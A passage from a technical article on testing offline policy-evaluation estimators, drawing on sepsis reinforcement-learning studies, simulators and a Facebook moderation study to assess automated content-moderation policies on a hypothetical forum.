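Part of the effect disappears because the prognosis model learned from threads that moderators had already calmed. It treats 53% as the normal rate for heated threads, when 70% would have turned hostile without help. If an intervention has the same effect in every case, the share that survives residualising is

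$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x)(1-p(x))\bigr]}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an intervention given the recorded features and $\bar p$ is its average. The stroke study's cautious figure of 27% for the loss comes from this ratio. On the forum, the loss would be 49%, because heat largely determines when moderators step in. If they had intervened in every heated thread, the prognosis model would have predicted 42% for those threads, and the benefit of intervening in them would have vanished completely.

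One remedy is to train the prognosis model only on threads that moderators left alone. It then predicts 70% for heated threads and 3% for calm ones, and the comparison gives the full 25.3 points. This requires enough untreated cases of every kind. Untreated cases are more common in moderation, where moderators leave most threads alone, than among the stroke patients, only 5.6% of whom went without the drugs. Untreated examples of the worst threads may still be scarce, since few moderators ignore them.

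The 25.3 points apply only to threads like those where moderators intervened. Subtracting them from the 13.05% expected without moderation would give a negative rate of hostility for "always intervene". The developer therefore still needs heat in the model that estimates the policy's value. Residualising is most useful as a check on that model. The developer can score the same fixed policies with both rewards and, if the gap between the policies changes, investigate why.

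The prognosis model must also exclude anything recorded after the decision. The stroke study's model included a classification of the stroke's cause that doctors finalise only at discharge, after the first treatment decision, though treatment probably has little influence on it. Including moderators' notes would be far worse, because a prognosis model trained on them across the whole log would subtract the entire effect of moderation.

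## Checking the estimators with naive policies and simulators

Every estimator described so far can return a precise but wrong number, and an ordinary log doesn't contain the true value needed to detect the error. A developer can still test an evaluation method in two ways before trusting it. The first is to score naive policies, which ignore the case, and check whether they get the low scores they should. The second is to run the method on simulated data, where the developer can also run each policy and measure its actual performance.

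### Policies that should score badly

Naive policies exposed the problem in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study, where never treating anyone appeared to be the best option. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran a much larger version of this test on intensive-care records of sepsis patients. They compared ten policies, of which five were naive, one was trained to imitate doctors and four were trained by offline reinforcement learning. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering every combination of policy, nine metrics, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds.

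One reward penalised abnormal vital signs and death, so scores were negative and those closer to zero were better. The doctors' observed return was −4.39. A policy that chose treatments at random, in the same proportions as the doctors, scored −3.78 by weighted importance sampling. Its choices did not depend on the patient's condition, yet it scored higher than the doctors and slightly higher than every learned policy. The table also shows the same estimator averaged over 100 resamples of the patients, and its scores under a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. DQN and CQL are two of the reinforcement learning algorithms.

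| Policy | Vital signs | Vital signs, resampled | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (observed) | −4.39 | −4.39 | 61.54 |
| Random at doctors' rates | −3.78 | −4.73 | 86.87 |
| Random, all treatments equally likely | −3.84 | −4.40 | 86.80 |
| Never treat | −4.58 | −5.76 | 84.29 |
| Always give maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −89.05 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −4.62 | 86.66 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −3.88 | 87.62 |
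| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | 89.37 |

Resampling alone moved the first random policy from above the doctors to below them. Under the survival reward, every policy in the table except the maximum-dose policy beat the doctors. Across all the metrics, DQN came first most often with the vital-signs reward and CQL with the survival reward. With a third reward, based on organ failure, imitation came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy.

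The study discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a survivor with an 18-step record, the longest that its 72-hour window allowed, had a return of $100 \times 0.99^{17} = 84.29$. Never treating and three other policies got exactly this score. Acting at random at doctors' rates scored 86.87, which matches the return of a survivor with a 15-step record. The estimates probably went wrong because, in each case, nearly all the weight fell on survivors with records of one length, perhaps on a single patient.

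The doubly robust estimator did no better. With the vital-signs reward, it scored all ten policies far above the doctors and ranked maximum doses for everyone second. With the survival reward, it scored all ten slightly below zero, far below the doctors' 61.54. Scores near zero under such different rewards suggest a fault in the outcome model or the implementation, and they are weak evidence about the treatments.

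Luo and colleagues treat any naive policy that beats the doctors as a sign of an unreliable evaluation. This assumes that the doctors are better, which is reasonable in intensive care but less certain on a forum. On the hypothetical forum, always intervening has a higher true value than the moderators' decisions because the reward doesn't penalize interventions. When a naive policy beats the moderators, the developer therefore has to check the reward as well as the estimator.

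An evaluation method can also give naive policies plausible scores and still be wrong about a learned one. Bora's Stanford student project, *Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied fitted Q-evaluation to 503 logged language lessons. A policy chose one of eight teaching moves at each turn, so the task is one of the closer parallels to moderating a conversation. Human tutors scored 26.55 on a measure of student engagement. Random moves scored 9.94, and always asking a follow-up question, as the tutors did in 73% of turns, scored 26.17. Both naive policies' scores are plausible, but a CQL policy scored 41.97, 58% above the tutors.

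Bora argues that this gain is an artifact, because the policy's overall mix of moves was close to the tutors' and its estimated value rose as it became less random. Neither point is decisive, since two policies can use the same mix of moves at different moments, and a good policy would also do better as it became less random. The reward's cap of 2.5 per turn is a stronger reason for doubt. Over a lesson of average length, about 20 turns, the discounted maximum is about 45. Unless lessons also became much longer, a score of 41.97 would require most student replies to have at least 30 words, but replies to follow-up questions averaged 17.6.

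### Estimates against measured returns

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates long-term patient care. Each simulated patient has one of 16 hidden disease states. The policy takes eight symptoms as input and can choose among 16 treatments up to eight times. The maximum return is 100, and a rule meant to represent ordinary clinical practice scored 39.3.

The simulator generated eight diseases. For each one, a simulated randomised trial supplied 131,072 episodes for training, and the researchers held back another 131,072 to test the estimators. They trained seven kinds of policy, estimated their values with five estimators, and then ran each policy on 1,000 new episodes to measure its actual return. The table gives the root mean square error for three of the estimators. Apart from behaviour cloning, the names in the first column are reinforcement learning algorithms.

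| Policy | Actual return | Error: plain importance sampling | Error: weighted importance sampling | Error: direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 18.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 32.7 | 61.4 | 23.0 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 81.0 | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 35.4 | 10.9 | 93.5 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 37.7 | 10.7 | 106.4 |

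CQL produced the best policies, and the errors for them ranged from 10.7 to 106.4 depending on the estimator. Every direct-method estimate for CQL and DQN exceeded 100, the highest possible return.

These conditions were more favourable than a real log's because the simulated trial assigned treatments without regard to the patient's condition, so there was no confounding. The difficulty was support, meaning how many episodes match the policy being evaluated. If all 16 treatments were equally likely, a policy with one fixed choice per situation would match the trial once in 16 decisions. About 32 of the 131,072 episodes would still match after three decisions, and only two after four. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it reproduces the trial's own mix of treatments, so even the average return in the log is a good estimate of its value.

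Hargrave and colleagues also measured how much probability each policy gave to the logged treatments. Ranking the policies by this probability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by average error. The estimates were therefore most reliable for the policies that differed least from the logged decisions.

They conclude that these estimators can't be trusted to predict performance in long-term care. Weighted importance sampling did a little better than that suggests. Its error for CQL was about 11 points, much smaller than CQL's 39-point lead over ordinary practice, so the estimator would usually have ranked the two correctly. But it was off by 61 points for EDAC, the worst policy. A developer with only the log would need another sign, such as the effective sample size, to tell the small error from the large one.

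Comparing good policies with one another was harder still. Estimates from plain importance sampling had a correlation of 0.90 with actual returns among the behaviour-cloning policies but only 0.17 among the CQL policies, partly because the CQL policies differed little, with average returns between 75.6 and 80.0 on the eight diseases.

### Newer benchmarks

Tests of estimators in 2025 and 2026 still depend heavily on simulated outcomes. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025), which combines several estimators into one, explains that few logged datasets come with a known policy value, and those that do offer only a fixed set of policies and sample sizes. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) uses three benchmarks. One is fully synthetic, one combines real articles with constructed actions and rewards, and one takes its rewards from a model trained on real film ratings.

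In a simple enough simulation, the developer can calculate a policy's true value exactly. Rawat does this for a simplified programme of family visits and applies seven estimators to the same data. The test is repeated 500 times, with the number of decisions varied from 4 to 64. For families in the middle condition, the logging policy makes a visit 40% of the time and the new policy 10%. If every family stayed in that condition, 500 records would have an effective sample size of about three after 16 decisions. An estimator that does well with four decisions may therefore fail with 16, so a moderation team should test with simulated threads as long as its real ones.

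*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) first screens a fixed list of policies with a doubly robust estimator. Where the truth is known, it then runs the same policies in a simulator to check the screening. It describes this check as evidence of best-case transfer, because the simulator matches the process that produced the data. A live forum would match its old log less closely.

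*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds more realistic simulators from hospital records. For sepsis, it has 770 patient-specific models that combine simplified physiological equations with corrections learned from data. Time is continuous, so a policy can also choose when to make its next decision, and safety is scored separately. Letting policies choose their timing improved the average organ-failure score for policies trained on one patient, on similar patients and on everyone. But for the first two kinds of policy, it reduced the share of time that patients spent within a safety limit, in one case from 91.5% to 88.4%. Each policy came from one training run, so these differences could be chance.

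MedGym measures policies by running them in simulators and doesn't score the estimators. The simulators were trained on records in which sicker patients received more treatment, so some of that confounding could carry over into the benchmark's ground truth. Its most useful idea for moderation is the separate safety score. A similar moderation benchmark could report wrongful removals separately from hostility.

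A moderation team can run an easier test on comments that people have already labelled. The labels determine the reward for both leaving and removing each comment. The team simulates moderators who act with known probabilities, hides the rewards for the actions they didn't take, and uses the estimator to score a new policy. It can then compare the estimate with the policy's value calculated from the full labels. It can also delete a field that the simulated moderators used, to see how much error a missing confounder causes. This only tests single decisions, because the labels don't show how a conversation would have continued.

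### The best-looking of 20 policies

Most developers evaluate many candidate policies and keep the one with the best estimate. Suppose 20 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. On average, the chosen policy will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. If the standard error is 50 hostile threads, its estimate will overstate the number of threads it keeps from turning hostile by about 93. With 500 candidates, as in the AI Clinician study, the overestimate is about three standard errors. Candidates scored on the same log share some of their errors, which reduces the overestimate. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve it.

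Selecting a policy by its estimated score is riskier when the estimates have unequal errors, because the noisiest candidates produce the most extreme estimates. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) shows this with policies trained on records from 18,377 intensive-care stays. Estimated survival was close to 100% for policies with a very small effective sample size and fell as that size grew. About 94% of the patients had survived under their doctors, so if an estimate rests on two of them, there is about an 88% chance that both survived and the policy gets a perfect score. One selected policy scored 96.88 on the test set with an effective sample size of 2.19. Most forum threads stay peaceful, so a moderation policy could also get a near-perfect score from an estimate that rests on only a few threads.

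Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size and choosing the policy with the highest estimate above it. They acknowledge that they set the minimums by hand. With the more stable of their two training methods, at every time-step size, some candidate policies beat the doctors' 94.09 on validation data. On the test set, 6 of the 16 selected policies scored below the doctors. Only one of the 16 had a 95% confidence interval entirely above the doctors' score, and it cleared that score by 0.03 points.

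The same thing can happen during training if an algorithm maximises an importance-weighted estimate. *Avoiding Overfitting to the Importance Weights in Offline Policy Optimization* (Liu and Brunskill, 2022) addresses this problem. The policy can inflate its estimate by disagreeing with the log wherever a case went badly, as Jeter and colleagues suspected the AI Clinician did. On the forum, a policy that had memorised the log could agree with the moderators on all 8,948 peaceful threads and disagree on all 1,052 hostile ones. Weighted importance sampling would then predict no hostility. The average weight would be about 1.8 instead of 1, which should alert the developer, but a policy that did this in only a few threads would be much harder to notice.

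Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't use these weights, and it did best in Tang and Wiens's comparison of methods for ranking sepsis policies. Ranking policies also requires less accuracy than estimating their values, because a method that overestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In the tutoring project, however, fitted Q-evaluation apparently overestimated one policy far more than the others, which is enough to rank the wrong policy first.

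### Seeds and time steps

Even a single algorithm produces different policies from different random seeds. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained one sepsis algorithm repeatedly, changing only the seed. The resulting policies recommended no vasopressor at 27% to 48% of time points, yet their estimated values were similar. Doctors had given no vasopressor 84% of the time.

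Design changes also affected the results. When Lu, Shahn and colleagues left past treatments out of the input, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every time point. They think the algorithm could no longer account for the cumulative harm of earlier doses. Moving from one-hour to four-hour steps reduced the "no vasopressor" share from 40% to 29%, though some of that drop is expected because a longer period is more likely to include a dose.

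A moderation team could retrain its policy with several random seeds and compare the threads in which each version intervenes. If the versions choose different threads but get similar estimates, the evaluation can't show which is better. These differences matter much more in heated threads than in calm ones, where intervening has little effect, so the team should look at the threads where the versions differ before choosing one.

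The length of the time step affects the evaluation as well as the policy. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached about 80 with one-hour steps and more than 350 with eight-hour steps, because longer steps give a policy fewer chances to disagree with the doctors. The policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were nevertheless the most stable overall. A forum that grouped its decisions by the hour would probably get a larger effective sample size than one that decided after every comment, but it would be evaluating a policy that reacts more slowly.

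### A final test set and a rule fixed in advance

To avoid selection bias, a team can divide its log into three parts, one for training, one for choosing among candidates and one for a final test. Before it sees any estimates, it should write down the candidates, the reward, the estimator, the minimum effective sample size and the rule for picking a winner. Different seeds count as different candidates. The team then scores the winner once on the final part. Since no choice depended on the threads in that part, selection can't have inflated the result.

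If the team dislikes the result and tries its second choice, it has used the final part of the data for selection and needs new threads for another final test.

Reserving threads for a final test leaves less data for each estimate. If the forum reserved 2,000 of its 10,000 threads, the effective sample size for "always intervene" would be about 28 in the final test, compared with 138 in the full log. A final test also can't correct an error that affects the whole log, such as a missing record of heat.

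### Naive policies for a moderation log

The table compares the true number of hostile threads in the hypothetical forum under each of four naive policies with the estimate from a log that omits heat. Under the moderators' own decisions, there were 1,052 hostile threads. The last policy intervenes in the longest tenth of threads, and the example assumes that a thread's length when the moderator sees it is unrelated to heat.

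| Naive policy | True hostile threads | Estimate without heat | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1,305 | 747 | If it beats the moderators, suspect that they stepped into worse threads for reasons missing from the log |
| Always act | 800 | 3,800 | If it wins, check whether the reward includes the cost of intervening; if it does terribly, suspect a missing confounder |
| Act at random in 10% of threads | 1,255 | 1,052 | If it equals the moderators, either their choice of threads didn't matter or the log omits what guided it |
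| Act on thread length alone | 1,255 | 1,052 | If it beats acting at random, check what the recorded length contains |

A policy that intervenes at random at the logged rate is an especially informative check, because it keeps the number of interventions the same but removes the moderators' judgement about where to use them. On the forum, that judgement prevents about 200 hostile threads. If an estimator doesn't account for heat or any other context, it assigns the random policy and the moderators' policy the same action probabilities, so every importance weight is 1 and the estimate is the logged average.

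The rule based on thread length needs the most care. Long threads may be more heated, so the rule could legitimately beat random action. But if the log stores each thread's final length, the rule benefits from leakage. The team should recalculate length from the comments present when the moderator acted, then score the rule again. If a learned policy still does no better than this rule, it may have learned little beyond thread length.

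## Evidence that requires new data

A team needs new data if its log doesn't record heat or contains no heated threads that moderators left alone. Some of this data takes only a few days of reviewers' time to collect, while other data requires the platform to change how it treats users.

### Reviewing untouched posts at random

The easiest new data to collect is a random sample of the unreviewed posts, which reviewers then read to supply some of the labels that selective labelling leaves out. The team that confirmed 2,000 violations in the 5,000 posts it reviewed unknowingly missed 950 in the other 95,000. If reviewers read 1,000 of those 95,000 at random, they would find about ten violations. Finding ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 460 to 1,740 for the number missed.

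For the policy that catches 1,800 of the confirmed violations and none of the missed ones, this puts recall between 48% and 73%. The range is wide, but it excludes the 90% estimated from the log. Reading 10,000 posts would narrow it to between 57% and 65%.

Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of posts by reading a larger share of those that a classifier scores as suspicious. Every post still needs a known chance of selection, and reviewers have to weight each post they read by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of posts contains 760 of the 950 missed violations. Reading 500 posts from that tenth and 500 from the rest would give about as precise an estimate as reading 2,000 at random.

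The sample should include some removed posts, without any sign of which they are. This prevents reviewers from deferring to the earlier decision and provides an estimate of wrongful removals.

Random review measures how much harm moderators missed, but not what acting on it would have achieved. It also can't show how every missed case would have developed if left alone, because reviewers have to intervene when they find a credible threat.

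### Asking experts about actions nobody took

Experts can fill part of that gap. A moderator could read a heated thread up to the point where a colleague intervened and estimate the chance that it would have turned hostile without the intervention. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows how to combine such judgements with logged data.

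Adding the judgements as extra cases gives wrong answers. Suppose the forum's moderators had intervened in all 1,500 heated threads and 100 calm ones. Experts then judge, correctly, that 70% of the heated threads and 3% of the calm ones would have turned hostile if left alone. If the developer adds these 1,600 judgements to the log as new threads, heated threads make up 26% of the data instead of 15%. The estimated hostility rate for "never intervene" is then 20.3%, but the true rate is 13.05%.

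The solution is to count each thread only once. If $g_i(a)$ is the experts' estimate of the reward for an action that the moderator did not take in case $i$, the simplest version of the estimator is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\pi(a_i \mid x_i)\, r_i + \sum_{a \neq a_i} \pi(a \mid x_i)\, g_i(a)\right]$$

To evaluate the "never intervene" policy, this method uses the logged outcome for threads that moderators left alone and the experts' judgement for the rest, which gives the correct count of 1,305 hostile threads. If some judgements are missing, a more general version divides each case's weight between the logged outcome and any available judgements.

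Tang and Wiens tested the idea on a sepsis simulator, using 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with outcomes ranging from −1 to 1. In a sequence of decisions, a clinician would have to predict everything that would follow under the new policy to judge a changed treatment perfectly. Clinicians are more likely to predict what would happen if usual care resumed after that treatment, so Tang and Wiens also tested judgements of this kind, with and without a statistical correction.

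| Method | Error | Rank correlation with true values | Effective sample size (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.113 | 0.60 | 77 |
| Judgements added as extra cases | 0.128 | 0.09 | 207 |
| New estimator, perfect judgements | 0.013 | 0.995 | 994 |
| New estimator, usual care resumes | 0.070 | 0.96 | 994 |
| New estimator, usual care resumes, corrected | 0.028 | 0.98 | 994 |

These gains are large, but the simulator generated the judgements and no clinician took part. The effective sample size is the same in the last three rows, although the error differs by a factor of five, so it can't be used to detect that the experts are wrong.

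Random mistakes did little damage in the simulations, even when they were large, but consistent mistakes are more serious. If the forum's experts put the risk in heated threads at 60% instead of 70%, the estimate for "never intervene" would fall by 150 threads. Moderators might also overrate the risk, because that makes their own interventions look more useful. One check is to have them judge threads that moderators left alone, without showing them the outcome.

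With five possible actions and ten decisions per thread, a full set of judgements for 100 threads would require 4,000 answers. Tang and Wiens suggest using a model to fill in missing judgements, and collecting human judgements only for policies that have passed every check on existing data.

### Running the policy silently

A team can also run a new policy on live data and record its decisions without carrying them out. Moderators work as usual and shouldn't see the policy's decisions, which might influence their own.

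Silent running is a good test for leakage. In a silent run, the policy that relies on moderators' notes would propose no interventions. Silent running also exposes fields that arrive too late and shows how much work a policy would create. The "always intervene" policy, for example, would require ten times as many interventions as the forum makes now.

Some shortcuts would remain, however. The policy that repeats the moderators' previous action would still agree with them 96% of the time, because the moderators would still supply that action. To expose this shortcut, the team would have to give the policy a history of its own proposed actions instead.

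Silent running can't measure a policy's effects, because every thread still develops under the moderators' decisions. But it can identify the threads worth studying. For the policy that intervenes only in heated threads, these are the roughly 700 where it disagrees with the moderators, so expert judgement is most useful there.

### Natural experiments at a threshold

Automatic moderation sometimes creates a natural experiment. Many platforms score each comment and act when the score crosses a threshold. A method called regression discontinuity compares comments just above the threshold with those just below it, which are almost the same but which the platform treats differently. If later behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, the treatment is the likely cause.

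Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to Facebook's system for enforcing its rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid a comment unless readers chose to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author, and it suspended repeat offenders for a day. The data covered 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million adult users in the United States between June and August 2022.

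In each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold. They counted the comments that followed and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They made similar counts for individual users over the next 7 to 28 days, leaving out any period of suspension. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold.

The threshold didn't completely determine the treatment. User reports could lead to a deletion below it, and other systems could spare a comment above it. The study therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method. If $S$ is the score, $t$ the threshold, $X$ whether Facebook deleted the comment and $Y$ the later outcome, the estimated effect is

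$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S \text{ just above } t] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S \text{ just below } t]}{\mathbb{E}[X \mid S \text{ just above } t] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid S \text{ just below } t]}$$

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion from 10% to 60% and reduced later violations by 0.05 per thread, the effect of a deletion would be 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 fewer later violations.

The table shows the main results for deletion, with 95% confidence intervals. "Interventions" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Short threads had 20 or fewer comments before the one in question.

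| Group | Change in interventions | Change in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Short threads, all users | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Short threads, without the author | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) |
| Longer threads, all users | +2.3 (−3.0 to 7.6) | +43 (−83 to 169) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
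| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.03) | −3.4 (−8.4 to 1.6) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) |

Short threads just below the deletion threshold averaged 1.5 later interventions and 27.7 later comments, so these effects are large. But deletion also cut the number of later comments roughly in half, which probably explains much of the fall in interventions, because people who write less have fewer chances to break the rules.

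The results for first-time offenders are better evidence that behaviour changed. In the first week, they wrote about a third fewer comments and had about half as many interventions as users just below the threshold. Over 28 days, the effect on commenting was no longer clear, but the effect on interventions remained. However, the 28-day totals include the first week, when more than half of the reduction in interventions occurred.

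Facebook's own systems also supplied the outcome data, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways those systems missed would appear to have reformed.

Hiding comments had no significant effect in any of the study's 24 comparisons, while deleting them had a significant effect in 13 of 24. In short threads, the confidence interval for hiding ran from 0.10 fewer interventions to 0.14 more, which excludes an effect as large as the estimate for deletion. Hiding might still have a larger effect at a different threshold, and it reduces how many people see a comment even if nobody's behaviour changes.

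Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the deletion results compare deletion with hiding, since Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold. The effect compared with doing nothing could be larger. The results also apply only near the thresholds, so they could help Facebook decide whether to lower the deletion threshold slightly, but they are weak evidence about deleting comments with much lower scores. The method can't be used where human moderators decide without a score.

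### What simulated platforms assume

Developers can try any policy on a simulated platform without risk, but the simulator can evaluate a policy only if it already models the effects of interventions.

In the simulation by Tessa and colleagues, a warning makes a user's later posts 10% less harmful on average. Removing a post makes the user's later posts 20% less harmful and the user 20% less active. Demoting a post reduces its contribution to harm, activity and engagement by 75% but does not change its author's behaviour. These figures draw on published measurements, and individual users' responses vary around them. The simulation also assumes that effects are permanent, that they add up independently, and that users don't influence one another.

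The Facebook study gives some support to the assumption about demotion, since hiding had no clear effect on users. However, it suggests that two of the other assumptions are wrong, because deletion's effect on commenting faded within weeks and deletions seem to have changed how other people in the thread behaved.

The simulated moderators that planned ahead also had the advantage of access to the distribution of effects the simulator used. The better of the two had a total loss of 0.061 under normal conditions, compared with 0.315 for a rule that chose an action from the harm score alone. A real platform would have to estimate those effects, so planning would probably help less.

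Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead simulate users in *PolicySim*, with up to 1,000 language-model agents. They trained the agents on data from real platforms, and the agents can post, reply, and follow or unfollow one another. The simulator represents moderation as the probability that a user's posts reach others. In one experiment, adjusting these probabilities reduced the share of misinformation from 40% to 24%, while a simpler algorithm reduced it to 26%.

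The trained agents chose the same kind of action as the real user 66% of the time, compared with 36% for a random baseline. Huang and colleagues also simulated reactions to news about abortion law and found that opinions moved in the expected direction. These checks concern ordinary behaviour and don't compare the agents' response to moderation with a response measured on a real platform. A more relevant check would be to recreate Facebook's deletion threshold in the simulator and see whether the agents react as Facebook's users did.

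### Randomising some decisions

Randomising an intervention is the most reliable way to learn what it does. For some heated threads, the forum's software would choose at random whether a moderator should intervene, then record the probability it used. The importance weights would be exact, and no unrecorded confounder could influence the choice. The team could also reuse the data to evaluate policies it designed later.

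The number of threads needed in each arm of the test is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of hostility without and with an intervention. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 70% and 42%, about 46 heated threads per arm are enough.

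Leaving 46 of the 92 heated threads alone would lead to about 13 more hostile threads than intervening in all 92, but only about 3 more than current practice, because moderators already leave 40% of heated threads alone. If the forum instead intervened in 90% of the threads in the test, it would need about 240 heated threads but would leave only 24 of them alone.

Smaller effects require much more data. If intervening reduced hostility only from 70% to 56%, the test would need about 180 threads per arm. For calm threads, where the rates are 3% and 2%, it would need about 3,800 per arm.

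A comparison of two policies can use fewer threads if it ignores those in which both would do the same thing. Comparing "never intervene" with "intervene in heated threads only" across all threads would take about 860 threads per arm. But the two policies differ only in heated threads. The comparison needs 46 of these, and about 310 threads would include that many.

Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Practical Improvements of A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, apply a similar idea to policies that spread their probability over several actions. The standard estimate in an A/B test is the difference between the two groups' averages, which is noisy even if the two policies are identical. Their estimators use importance weights to reduce the noise from decisions on which the policies agree, without introducing bias. The platform has to know how likely both policies were to take each action,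 so it has to run both on every thread, even though only one of them acts.

### Harm, interference and evasion

Randomisation can mean leaving harmful content up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite this as a reason moderation experiments are difficult, and warn that malicious users could exploit the experiments. Platforms can limit the harm by randomising only cases on which reasonable moderators disagree, or by randomising between two active responses, such as a warning and a removal. The results then apply only to the kinds of cases the platform randomised.

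People can exploit the randomness most easily if the software makes a new random choice for every post. If it leaves up 10% of a certain kind of post, someone who submits ten copies has a 65% chance that at least one survives. Making a single choice for each author or each message would prevent this, although people could still open new accounts or change the wording.

Another problem is that deleting one person's comment can affect how other people behave. On Facebook, the estimated effect of deletion in short threads was almost as large when the researchers excluded later comments by the person whose comment was deleted. A test that randomised individual comments would probably understate the effect, because a deletion could also calm people whose comments were in the control group.

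Randomising whole threads reduces this problem, but people can carry a quarrel from one thread to another. Randomising whole communities would deal with that too, but it would require more threads. If each community supplied 20 heated threads whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, the test would need about 90 threads per arm instead of 46. Four or five communities per arm could supply that many, but a reliable comparison would need more communities. Sakhi and colleagues assume that a decision about one user doesn't affect another, so their method does not solve this problem.

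A two-week test also measures a policy before most spammers have learned to get around it. Permanently randomising a small share of decisions would show whether the policy's effect fades.

### Choosing which policies to test live

Live tests are slow, so companies use offline estimates to choose which candidates to test live. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes this practice at a payments company whose software adjusts transactions to make banks more likely to approve them. In one internal analysis, 58% of A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing a year. Egg reports a strong correlation between offline estimates and A/B results, and about 80% accuracy for a model that predicts outcomes directly, which presumably means the model correctly predicted the results of four in five tests.

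A screen with that accuracy would be useful but not decisive. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are better than the current policy, and the screen classifies 80% of both good and bad candidates correctly. It would pass 16 good candidates and 16 bad ones. The company would run 32 live tests instead of 100, and half of the tested candidates would be better than the current policy instead of a fifth, but four good candidates would never be tested.

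Adyen's models normally don't choose at random, so most of the log contains no action probabilities. The company relies on traffic where the system deliberately explores, because it can calculate the probabilities there. New policies differ greatly from random exploration, which produces large importance weights, so Egg's team wants to make the ordinary policy partly random as well. Payments are an easier case than moderation because the bank usually answers at once and one customer's payment rarely changes what another customer does.

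Sakhi and colleagues are more cautious about off-policy methods, which they say "cannot replace the gold standard A/B Testing protocol". Meta used a simulator to choose an algorithm for its review queue, then measured the gain in a live test.

Screening is more reliable for policies that resemble current practice. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) therefore design policies that stay close to it in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They train a decision tree to predict doctors' choices, and the tree sorts patients into groups that doctors treat alike. The simplest policy always recommends the most common treatment in each group. Other versions choose among the two or three most common treatments, either in the same proportions as doctors do or by picking the one with the best average outcome. Because the policy is a tree, a doctor can read its rules and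 look for mistakes.

The table shows average results for sepsis over 50 random splits of the data, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, at doctors' rates | 75.1 | 629 |
| Three most common, best outcome | 85.3 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning, four algorithms | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
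| Random treatment | 97.9 | 2 |

Random treatment had the highest estimate, but that estimate depended on about two patients. Choosing treatments by their outcomes also reduced the effective sample size to almost nothing, even though the policy could only pick treatments that doctors often used. Always choosing the most common treatment gave a more trustworthy estimate, but its lead over the doctors was small compared with the variation between splits. The results were clearer for rheumatoid arthritis. There, the same kind of policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for reinforcement learning, and its lead over the doctors was larger than the variation between splits.

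On the forum, the equivalent policy is to intervene only in heated threads. It stays close to the logged decisions, so its effective sample size is about 9,000, compared with 138 for "always intervene". However, it would not prevent the 85 additional hostile threads that intervening in every calm thread would prevent.

The harm is greater if most moderators are wrong. Suppose they had intervened in only 40% of heated threads, which would have resulted in 1,136 hostile threads. The most common action would then be to leave a thread alone, and doing so every time would raise the number of hostile threads to 1,305. The team could see this in the log before launch, but couldn't use the log to find a better action that moderators had never tried. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may not be the best ones the data could support.

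### Releasing a policy in stages

Even after a successful test, a platform can limit the damage from a mistake by releasing the policy to a small share of threads first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. The team should decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout.

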